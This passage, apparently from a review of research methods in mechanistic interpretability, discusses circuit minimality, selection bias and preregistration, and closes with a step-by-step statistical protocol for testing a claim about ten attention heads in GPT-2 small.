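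Later work has mostly addressed minimality. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that removing one edge at a time can't rule out a smaller combination that works just as well. It trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then tests every subset of the circuits that are small enough. There were 19 of these, with up to 13 edges, and they took 5,952 tests. Its largest circuit has 1,976 edges, far too many to test this way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality and seeks mathematical proof instead of statistical evidence. The weakest grade requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal would break it. A stronger grade requires that removing any single component would break it, though a smaller circuit might still exist.

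None of this corrects for how researchers found the circuit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that confidence intervals are too optimistic when a researcher scans many components or circuits and reports the best. It suggests a Bonferroni correction and recommends showing both the corrected interval and the uncorrected estimate, so readers can see how much the selection matters.

### Committing in advance

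In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to suit the results. But with a released model, a researcher could run the whole experiment in private, then register the version that worked.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a study in which the researchers registered four hypotheses about language models, along with a Bonferroni correction. They had already seen one model's accuracy on two of the benchmarks, which they disclosed in the registration. All the computing for the study cost less than $5, so a less honest researcher could easily have tried dozens of versions before registering one.

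In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, she runs the experiment on it. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies.

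They tested this with two tasks that had no real effect to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, when the second day's meals were no lower on average. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect in one model, it did not produce one in the next model 73.9% of the time in the first task and 72.7% in the second.

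The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The team counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so another such model would fail to repeat the effect about 69% of the time. The team chose a low threshold on purpose and reports results for others. It also preregistered its own study. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect in the previous model, six failed to produce one in the first eligible model released afterwards. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

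The proposal doesn't transfer directly to claims about particular components, because a claim about ten heads in GPT-2 can't be tested on the next model, which has different heads. A researcher could instead register the search procedure and predict, for example, that the ten heads it finds in the new model will matter more than random ones. She would need access to that model's internals, and if the prediction failed, she wouldn't know whether the original finding was luck or the models differed.

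Some interpretability researchers already preregister parts of their work. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares different models' internal representations, calculated predictions from single models before computing any score that compared the new models. It lists every prediction that failed. Ten of the files that record the plans and predictions are not yet public, so outsiders can't check those.

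In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism, and a third that later showed both were partly right. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms, and negative or partial results, and would gradually agree on guidelines. Software would trace which evidence each claim depends on and could help auditors check whether a hypothesis was preregistered.

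Negative results are probably the most useful part of the platform for dealing with selection, because readers can only allow for failed searches they know about. But the platform depends on users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited any.

### A protocol for ten heads

Suppose a researcher believes that ten attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out task T. She has written 40 templates with 100 prompts each. She could test the claim like this:

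1. **Count the candidates.** There are 144 heads and about 770 trillion possible sets of ten. She also lists every score, ablation method and threshold she has tried.
2. **Select on 20 templates.** She can search these prompts in any way and as often as she likes. She then publishes the list of ten heads and the plan for the remaining steps.
3. **Test on the other 20 templates.** Ideally, someone else wrote these, with different vocabulary. She ablates the ten heads and measures the fall in accuracy. Since she is testing only one set, she doesn't have to correct for the 770 trillion. If she brought three sets to this stage, each would need p ≤ 0.017.
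4. **Compare with matched random heads.** She draws 999 sets of ten from the other 134 heads, matched by layer and typical output size, and ablates each set on the same prompts. If k of them do at least as much damage, p = (1 + k)/1,000. If most of her heads are in one layer, she will have to match more loosely, because each layer has only 12.
5. **Run the search on randomized networks.** A random network can't do the task, so ablation has no accuracy to remove. She compares the selection scores instead. If random copies contain heads with equally high scores, the score says little about what the network learned, although the ablation result may still hold. Which parts to randomize depends on the claim.
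6. **Test the ten heads alone.** Ablating them can show that the network needs them, but "carry out" is a stronger claim. She therefore ablates the other 134 heads and checks whether the network can still do the task. She also ablates the ten heads on unrelated tasks, in case losing them harms everything.
7. **Report the effect with an interval.** Suppose accuracy falls by 31 percentage points without the ten heads and by 7 points on average without a random set. The difference is 24 points. If it varies between the 20 templates with a standard deviation of 12, the 95% interval is 24 ± 2.09 × 12/√20, or about 18 to 30 points.

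In the last step, she treats each template as one observation. If she treated all 2,000 prompts as independent, and the difference varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 50 points, the interval would narrow to about 22 to 26 points. She should also decide beforehand how many prompts to run. If she wants to stop as soon as the result is clear, she needs the kind of interval that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses, which stays valid however often she checks.

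If the heads pass, she can say that GPT-2 small relies on them for this task much more than on comparable heads, across varied templates. But another set of ten might do equally well. Testing the 999 random sets requires about two million runs of short prompts, which is manageable for a model as small as GPT-2 but would take a lot of compute for a large one.

The protocol leaves room for exploratory work, which has produced many of the field's ideas. It doesn't limit what a researcher may do in step 2, and she can stop there and publish the ten heads as a lead, without a p-value, as long as she says that she found them by searching. Lan and colleagues answer the objection that rules like these would stifle exploration by saying that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and that researchers should drop any that prove arbitrary.

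*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shows how both kinds of work can appear in one paper. After a pilot on 40 neurons, the researchers wrote down three possible outcomes and what each would mean, then extended the study to 400. They separately list the analyses they had not preregistered. One of these revealed an overlap between training and test data in delphi, a tool for scoring explanations of features. They noticed the overlap while copying how delphi samples text.
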